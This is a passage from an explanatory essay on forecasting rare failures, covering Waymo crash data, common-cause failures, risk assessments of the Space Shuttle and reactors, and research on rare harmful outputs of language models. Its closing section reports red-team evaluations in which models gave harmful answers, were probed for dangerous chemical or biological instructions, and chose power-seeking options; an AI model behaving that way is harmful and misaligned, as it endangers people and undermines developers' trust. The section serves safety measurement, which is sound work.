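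Other drivers therefore limit Waymo's safety, but the limit depends on the type of crash. If the company eliminated every injury crash except rear-end crashes, its reduction in injury crashes would rise from 82 to 91 per cent. Smoother braking, better places to stop and automatic brakes in the cars behind might prevent some of the rear-end crashes too. This limit applies to one careful car in today's traffic, and safety could improve further as other cars improved. If human drivers caused 92 per cent of Waymo's remaining crashes, replacing half of those drivers with equally careful machines would cut the remaining rate by nearly half, provided that the machines did not introduce new kinds of crash.

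### The mistakes that remain

Most of the likely mistakes Understanding AI found involved excessive caution. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

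Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out such a crash even on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company excludes these crashes because police records also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. But driverless cars may stop in live lanes more often than human drivers do, and if so, the rule hides part of the difference. The effect is probably small for now, since the Waymo was untouched in only two of the 78 crashes.

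Deciding whether to move or stay still after a collision is difficult because either can cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked, ran over his foot, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off. Pulling over and staying still are both usually sensible after a collision, but each was wrong in one of these cases. A human driver would probably have noticed the person under the car or heard the shouting.

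Driverless cars can also have mechanical failures that no improvement in driving software would prevent. In an earlier review of 45 serious crashes, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* found that the clearest case against the company was a crash in Austin, where a front wheel came off and left a passenger with a minor injury.

### Deaths

Waymo has not published a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. According to Zipper, its cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. This simple calculation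 makes Waymo look more dangerous than the average driver.

Two events are too few to support that conclusion, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 85 per cent below the national average to more than four times that average. The calculation is also biased against Waymo, because it repeats the mistake of comparing vehicles with crashes. One of the two events was a seven-car collision in San Francisco. The national average counts a death in such a crash once against the miles driven by all seven cars, while Raifman counts it in full against Waymo's miles alone. On the other hand, the national average includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more often, so it makes human drivers look worse than they would on Waymo's streets.

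In the other fatal crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it does not measure deaths.

One recent crash could raise Waymo's total of serious crashes from three to five, because Waymo counts each crashed vehicle separately. On 16 November 2026, three people were hurt, one with life-threatening injuries, in a Phoenix crash involving two Waymos (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that both cars were stopped when a speeding vehicle hit one and pushed it into the other.

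Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but the test no longer applies because there have been two fatal crashes. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take about two billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that total in eight or nine years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

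## Failures that strike all copies of a system at once

In Waymo's crash rates, each crash counts as a separate event, but a single software fault can affect all of the company's cars on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components, or several copies of a system, that should fail independently. They encountered this problem in machines that rely on backups long before driverless cars existed.

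### How a shared cause limits a backup

Suppose a chemical plant has two automatic shutdown systems, or channels, and each fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it). If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million demands, like the pair of aircraft backups described earlier.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room that houses them or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. Engineers call this share β, and the calculation the beta-factor model. If each channel fails with probability q, the chance that all n channels fail together is roughly

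βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The table gives the number of times per million demands that every channel fails.

| Channels | No shared causes | 5 per cent of causes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.009 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 5.000 |

With shared causes of failure, the pair fails 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel lowers the failure rate by less than 0.2 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it below five per million.

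Adding more copies cannot bring the failure rate below this floor, but engineers can lower the floor itself. If they make each channel ten times as reliable, or cut the share of failures that have a shared cause (β) from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it drops to about 0.5 per million. Separate rooms, different suppliers and different maintenance crews all reduce β. Its value is hard to estimate because joint failures are too rare for one plant to measure. The model is also crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel.

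### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so a second computer running the same software does not protect against a design fault. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the program to the same specification and the computers vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, none of them has to be exceptionally reliable, and one enthusiast suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

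*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

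Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. The excess was far greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together 704 times, although independent failures would produce this less than once in a million cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

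About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these angles. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had not copied from each other, and the early analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

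One objection to the experiment is that the programmers were students, not professional engineers, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. They accepted that the result might not extend to other applications, and concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

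### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a formula. Let θ be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If we pick two programs at random and run them on a random input, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

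(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The two agree only if the variance is zero, that is, if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that no program fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and that a tenth of all programs fail on each of the remaining 1 per cent. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. In this example, both fail on one in 10,000, because the first fails only on hard inputs, where the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing rather than 0.1 per cent.

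Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they invented several distributions to see how much voting would reduce failures. In one, a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

Majority voting makes failure more likely on any input that most programs fail on. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, one program has a 60 per cent chance of failing, while a majority vote among three has a 65 per cent chance. In another of the invented distributions, a tiny share of inputs each cause at least half of all programs to fail, and the system's failure rate never falls below five in a million, however many versions vote. Like the floor in the beta-factor model, this floor can move if the programmers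 learn to handle the hard inputs.

### What different designs still achieve

Separate versions are still much better than one. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used the data from the 27 programs to calculate that a vote among three, averaged over every possible trio, would fail 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640 times, so shared mistakes removed most of the expected benefit. In a later experiment with 20 programs, which included simulated sensor failures, the improvement ranged from 2 to 64 times depending on the conditions.

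The two experiments conflict on whether engineers should pay for three ordinary programs or one very good one. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the worst of the 27 programs to imitate a better development process, the advantage of voting shrank at first and then mostly grew. In the later experiment, voting tended to help less in conditions where the individual programs were more reliable. A review by the same researchers, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

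Using different programs is most useful where the system can respond safely when they disagree, because two programs then only have to avoid making the same mistake at the same time. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected when their programs disagreed, since the crew could land safely without them. It also helps to require each team to use a different method, as well as keeping the teams apart. If one program works from temperature and the other from pressure, a situation that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

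Writing several versions of a program has recently become cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using large language models to produce many programs from one specification. On Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the benefit depends on whether these programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Models trained on much the same public code could easily make the same mistakes, and ten versions from one model may vary less than ten versions by different people.

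Machine-learning systems that check one another may also fail together. Waymo (2026) says that each of its cars has a separate AI-based layer that checks every path the driving software proposes and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Such a checker can catch a bad plan made from good information, but if both systems fail to recognise a closed lane, neither will reject a plan to drive into it.

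### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog left some cars stopped in the street.

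A small change in demand can overwhelm an arrangement like this. If the staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars send three, hardly any car waits. If the cars send twelve, the queue grows by two every minute, and a car that joins after half an hour waits six minutes. Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car at a broken light, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages, but it failed when hundreds of cars met the same problem at once.

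In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles were in the blackout area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company keeps its normal stoppage figures confidential, so the city cannot tell how many of the 1,593 were due to the blackout. Requests for help began to rise well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5.55.

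*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, a harm that a crash rate does not include, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

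Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but it was a common-cause failure either way, because all the cars depended on the same remote staff. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if the company handles each car separately.

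### One fault and one repair

The June 2026 recall was for a fault in Waymo's driving software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, either because they did not recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, all capable of driverless freeway travel. The report estimates that 100 per cent of them had the defect, whereas in a recall for a badly made part, often only some of the cars contain it.

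The report gives dates for 13 events: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Independent mistakes would have been scattered over those five weeks, but 12 of the 13 fell on two days. After one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake for as long as the closure is there.

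The repair spread as widely as the fault. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events, began installing new software on 16 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. No authority could teach thousands of human drivers a new response in 13 days. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) notes that this was the company's second recall in just over a month. A recall shows that a fault existed, but we would also expect repeated recalls from a company that finds faults in service and removes them.

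An update can introduce a fault into every car. Companies can reduce this danger by sending the update to a few cars first, though that mainly catches common faults. If a new fault causes trouble once per million miles and the first group drives 100,000 miles, the fault has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing up. That chance is close to zero if the fault matters only during a blackout and no blackout occurs in that time.

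A company could also run two different driving programs, each on half its fleet, so that no single fault affected more than half the cars. But each program would then accumulate driving time half as fast, which would double Bishop and Bloomfield's upper limit on its failure rate after a given time. Developing two programs would also cost far more. A single program improved with data from the whole fleet would probably prevent more everyday crashes, but two programs give better protection against a fleet-wide disaster.

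### Average risk and the worst day

Two fleets can have the same average failure rate but pose very different dangers. For example, Fleets A and B might each have 1,000 cars, with each car having a serious failure once in 100 years on average. Fleet A's cars fail independently, while Fleet B's fail only when a shared fault makes all 1,000 fail on the same day, which happens once a century on average.

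| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.005% | 99% |
| Most likely total after ten years | about 100 | 0 |
| Worst day in a century | probably 2 failures | 1,000 failures, if the fault strikes |

A passenger faces the same risk in either fleet, but simultaneous failures are more dangerous for the city. Its hospitals and fire crews can deal with two failures in a day, but 1,000 could overwhelm them, and people would then die who would have survived an isolated accident.

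Fleet B also looks better for most of its life. It has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten years, or 10,000 car-years, without a failure. Applying the rule of three to that record would suggest that each car fails less than once in 3,300 years, when the true rate is once in 100 years. The rule requires independent trials, and for a fault that strikes every car at once, ten years of service provides only ten years of evidence, however many cars there are. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore strong evidence about ordinary injury crashes but much weaker evidence about city-wide emergencies, because its cars have met few of them.

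Real fleets have both kinds of failure, and a company can reduce the shared kind before it happens. After the blackout, Waymo set up an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It also set up a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. SFMTA disagreed, arguing that the risk to the whole city grows with the number of cars, and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

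Waymo's changes deal with the blackout that already happened, but an earthquake could block streets, start fires and cut off mobile networks at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could then obstruct rescue crews. San Francisco wants companies to rehearse such events with its emergency services, on paper and, where necessary, on the road.

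## How rare failures are forecast and how the forecasts have fared

No fleet of robotaxis has been through a major earthquake, so any estimate of the harm they would do has to be a forecast. Engineers have forecast rare failures of missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors since the 1960s, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Fault trees and event trees

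The oldest method divides an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts with a mishap and works forward to its possible outcomes. Using the two together is called probabilistic risk assessment. A NASA guide traces fault trees to American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s.

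Suppose a fuel tank has an automatic shut-off that should stop the flow when the tank is full. Engineers estimate that when the shut-off is needed, there is a 0.004 chance that its level sensor has failed and a 0.005 chance that its valve sticks. The shut-off also fails if the mains power (0.01) and the backup battery (0.1) are both out. Both must fail together, so we multiply their probabilities to get 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Any one of the three problems disables the shut-off, so we add their probabilities to get the chance that it fails when needed, which is 0.004 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.01.

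Suppose the tank starts to overfill once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and spilled fuel catches fire one time in five. The event tree has four outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stops the flow | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Shut-off stops the flow | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Spill without a fire | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.8 | 0.00008 |
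| Fire | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.00002 |

The forecast is one fire in 50,000 years, and it can be made before any fire occurs. But the multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If the alarm and the shut-off share a level sensor, fires become almost five times as frequent. The tree also omits causes that nobody thought of. If lorries hitting the pipe start a fire once in 5,000 years, the true rate is 11 times the forecast.

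Engineers can correct some of these numbers once a system is in service. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Their target is at most one sideways exit from the runway per million taxi operations, which would take a long time to check directly. But several barriers, including a backup controller and emergency braking, can keep a fault from causing such an exit, and each barrier fails often enough for the failures to be counted. The counts can also reveal a gradual drift towards danger like the one Amalberti described in hospitals.

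### Precursors

Precursor analysis starts from near misses that have already happened. For each one, engineers use an event tree to estimate the chance that it would have become an accident, given what had already failed. They then add up these chances and divide by the exposure:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / exposure

If 500 reactor-years of operation produced 40 near misses that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown, and five that each had a 1 in 100 chance, the probabilities add up to 0.09. Dividing 500 by 0.09 gives an estimate of about one meltdown per 5,600 reactor-years.

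A 1982 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied this method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which the industry's own safety institute considered far too high. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another case, though at the estimated rate we would have expected 8 to 20. The estimate may have been too high, but operators also changed equipment and training after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so we cannot tell from this record how wrong it was.

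Precursors help only if someone recognises them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The reactor was running at 9 per cent power, and the operators found the problem after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running near full power. The operators there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

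The probability assigned to each near miss also comes from an event tree, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as any other event-tree estimate.

### Extrapolating from near misses

With extreme value theory, forecasters measure how close each near miss came to disaster instead of judging it. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In traffic, the measurement can be the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed, and is zero in a crash.

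*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* describes two ways to choose the data, which this 2023 review calls block maxima and peaks over threshold. Analysts can take the worst value in each hour or day, or every value beyond a threshold. With a threshold, they usually fit a generalised Pareto distribution. Given that an event is past the threshold, the probability that it goes at least x further is

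(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how widely the values spread, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

Suppose a camera at a junction records 100 encounters a week with a time to collision under one second. A crash corresponds to a time of zero, so if the scale parameter is 0.1 seconds, a crash lies ten times the scale beyond the threshold. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the shape parameter.

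| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter is a crash | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | No crashes, ever |
| −0.05 | 0.00000095 | One in 200 years |
| 0 | 0.000045 | One in 4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.00098 | 5 a year |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 | 21 a year |

Changing the shape from 0 to 0.2 makes a crash about 90 times as likely. With a week of data, or 100 encounters, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1, which is too large to rule out any row of the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 encounters, or two years of recording.

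Songchitruksa and Tarko tested such forecasts in 2006 on right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that they based the forecasts on the time between one car leaving the point where two paths cross and another arriving there, without using accident records. When they compared the forecasts with past crashes, seven of the twelve fell within the range that chance would allow. If the forecasts were accurate and the ranges were the usual 95 per cent ones, we would expect about eleven to do so. Songchitruksa and Tarko attributed part of the uncertainty to the short observation period.

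More data would not fix every problem. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* notes that the extrapolation requires the process to behave smoothly beyond the observed range. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) assumes that collisions are the most extreme cases on the same scale as near misses. But most near misses may involve drivers who notice the danger late and brake, while many crashes involve drivers who never notice it, in which case near misses are of little use for predicting those crashes.

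### Simulating dangerous cases

Engineers can also create the rare cases in a simulator. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) collects near misses from simulated traffic and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Other methods oversample dangerous situations until the simulated cars crash, then correct for the oversampling.

The usual correction is importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits one in 100 of those pedestrians. The crash rate is one in ten million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about ten million trips to produce one crash. If engineers make a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips, 10,000 trips produce about 50 crashes. Pedestrians now appear 50,000 times too often, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash, and the estimate is again

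50 / (50,000 × 10,000) = 1 in 10 million

In each stage of multilevel splitting, engineers run many simulations, keep the 10% that come closest to a crash, and make slightly altered copies of them to run in the next stage. If 10% of the runs pass each of six stages, the probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Henry Liu's group at Michigan reported in 2023 that simulated drivers trained to behave dangerously at well-chosen moments could make such tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But correcting for the added danger requires knowing how often pedestrians really step into the road, and if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the final rate. The search may also miss a kind of crash entirely, which would make the estimate too low without any sign of the error in the results.

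### Asking experts

When there are no data to extrapolate or simulate from, analysts ask experts, and they can use structured methods to judge how much weight each expert deserves. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the answer 90 per cent of the time. An expert with accurate ranges would capture five or fewer of ten answers only about once in 600 tries, so the analyst has good reason to give less weight to an expert who scores that low.

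Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well, which is useful because overconfidence is common. But the questions used to test them are usually about ordinary quantities, and skill at those may not carry over to events with a probability of one in a million.

The rule for combining estimates can also matter as much as the estimates themselves. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100, according to the space history site collectSPACE. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 1 in 200. Their geometric mean, which averages their exponents when they are written as powers of 10, is about 1 in 3,200.

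### The Space Shuttle

The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy" (quoted in The New York Times, 2005). NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39 per cent at the engineers' rate.

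The managers did not derive their figure from a fault tree. According to NASA, a calculation early in the Apollo programme of the chance of a successful moon landing was so discouraging that the agency largely gave up such calculations until after Challenger. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

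The Challenger accident had useful precursors. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, especially in cold weather. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger took off, and would have been about 2 per cent at 60°F. But they made this estimate after the accident, when everyone knew which part had failed. They also had to extrapolate a long way, because the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F.

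Formal risk assessments of the space shuttle from the early 1990s were still too optimistic, partly because they left out many human causes of failure. A much larger assessment near the end of the programme put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. By then, two shuttles had been lost in 129 flights, or about one in 65. The estimate agrees well with this record, but the analysts already knew about both accidents and had nearly 30 years of flight experience to draw on.

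NASA then applied the late model to earlier flights in a study called *Shuttle Risk Progression*. According to collectSPACE, the estimated risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. At those rates, 25 flights would produce 2.6 losses on average, with a 25 per cent chance of at most one. If these estimates are roughly right, even the engineers underestimated the early risk by a factor of ten, and NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights before the first loss.

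### Reactor meltdowns

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first full risk assessment of nuclear power. His team drew fault and event trees for two American plants and estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers in 1978 praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

The world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and have now run for about 21,000. Cores melted in three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and some critics also count earlier accidents that melted a small part of a core, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan and Chapelcross in Scotland, and the two at Saint-Laurent in France.

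| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years per meltdown, to March 2011 | To 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known accidents | 3 | 4,800 | 7,000 |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 2,900 | 4,200 |
| The same, plus the four partial melts | 9 | 1,600 | 2,300 |

Every figure in the table is worse than Rasmussen's, though some of the gap could be chance. At his rate, we would expect about one accident over 21,000 reactor-years, with a 9 per cent chance of three or more. If we treat the five reactors as independent cases, the chance of five or more is about 0.5 per cent. The three at Fukushima were not independent, because the same tsunami knocked out their power supplies. But counting Fukushima as one event leaves out two melted cores, and Rasmussen's figure was per reactor.

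The estimated rate of meltdowns also depends on when the count ends. Estimates published just after the Fukushima accident overstate how often meltdowns happen, because the count ends with one. No meltdown has happened since, which has lowered the observed rate by almost a third.

Defenders of the forecast say it covered only American reactors, and Chernobyl's design would never have won approval in the United States. American plants have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22 per cent, so the American record is compatible with his forecast. It is also compatible with a rate more than 20 times as high. Excluding a design is reasonable if it is truly different, but if people decide which designs count only after an accident, the forecast can never be proved wrong.

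International safety advisers have since set targets of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones. The worldwide record is close to the first target. By the rule of three, confirming that plants meet the second would take 300,000 reactor-years without severe core damage.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can run a small model billions of times, measure how often a rare output occurs, and check a forecast against that rate, which reactor engineers could never do with reactors.

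Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources, such as scrambled Python code. For each source, they picked 256 tokens that a model produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They allowed each forecasting method only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use.

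Importance sampling worked best. It searched for inputs that produced the chosen token, then corrected for the bias the search introduced. The main alternative measured numbers inside the model, split each measurement into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, which is also the assumption behind multiplying probabilities in a fault tree. This produced a huge number of artificial samples from a small number of real ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling, and it has the potential advantage of not needing to find an input that causes the failure.

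Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's original comparison was flawed because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, was right more often on average, but its errors were more scattered.

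They also found that their method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, as they might be for a catastrophic failure, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate.

These tests concern single tokens from tiny models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers from models with one billion to about 14 billion parameters. They asked each model 313 harmful questions and had another AI system judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

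To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. But small changes in wording had an enormous effect. After a harmless-looking rewording of one question about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording of a question can therefore be almost useless for forecasting how often a model will answer harmfully when millions of people ask it in their own words.

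Researchers are still looking for ways to sample with less computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) adapts splitting to text by pausing partly written answers and shifting computation to the more informative ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

### From a small test to a large deployment

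A developer may test a model on 1,000 questions and then release it to users who ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to estimate how likely the worst question in a large deployment would be to produce an unwanted behaviour. They scored each test question based on its probability of producing that behaviour. These scores can be useful even if the behaviour never appeared in the test. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

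Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst in 10,000 will have a 1 per cent chance and the worst in 100,000 a 10 per cent chance. A test of 1,000 questions could therefore produce no harmful answers and still provide evidence that the risk would be much higher with more questions.

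Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so if both results cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

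Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked for a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast whether instructions from developers, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The average absolute error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases where developers most need a forecast, those in which no such choice had been likely during the test.

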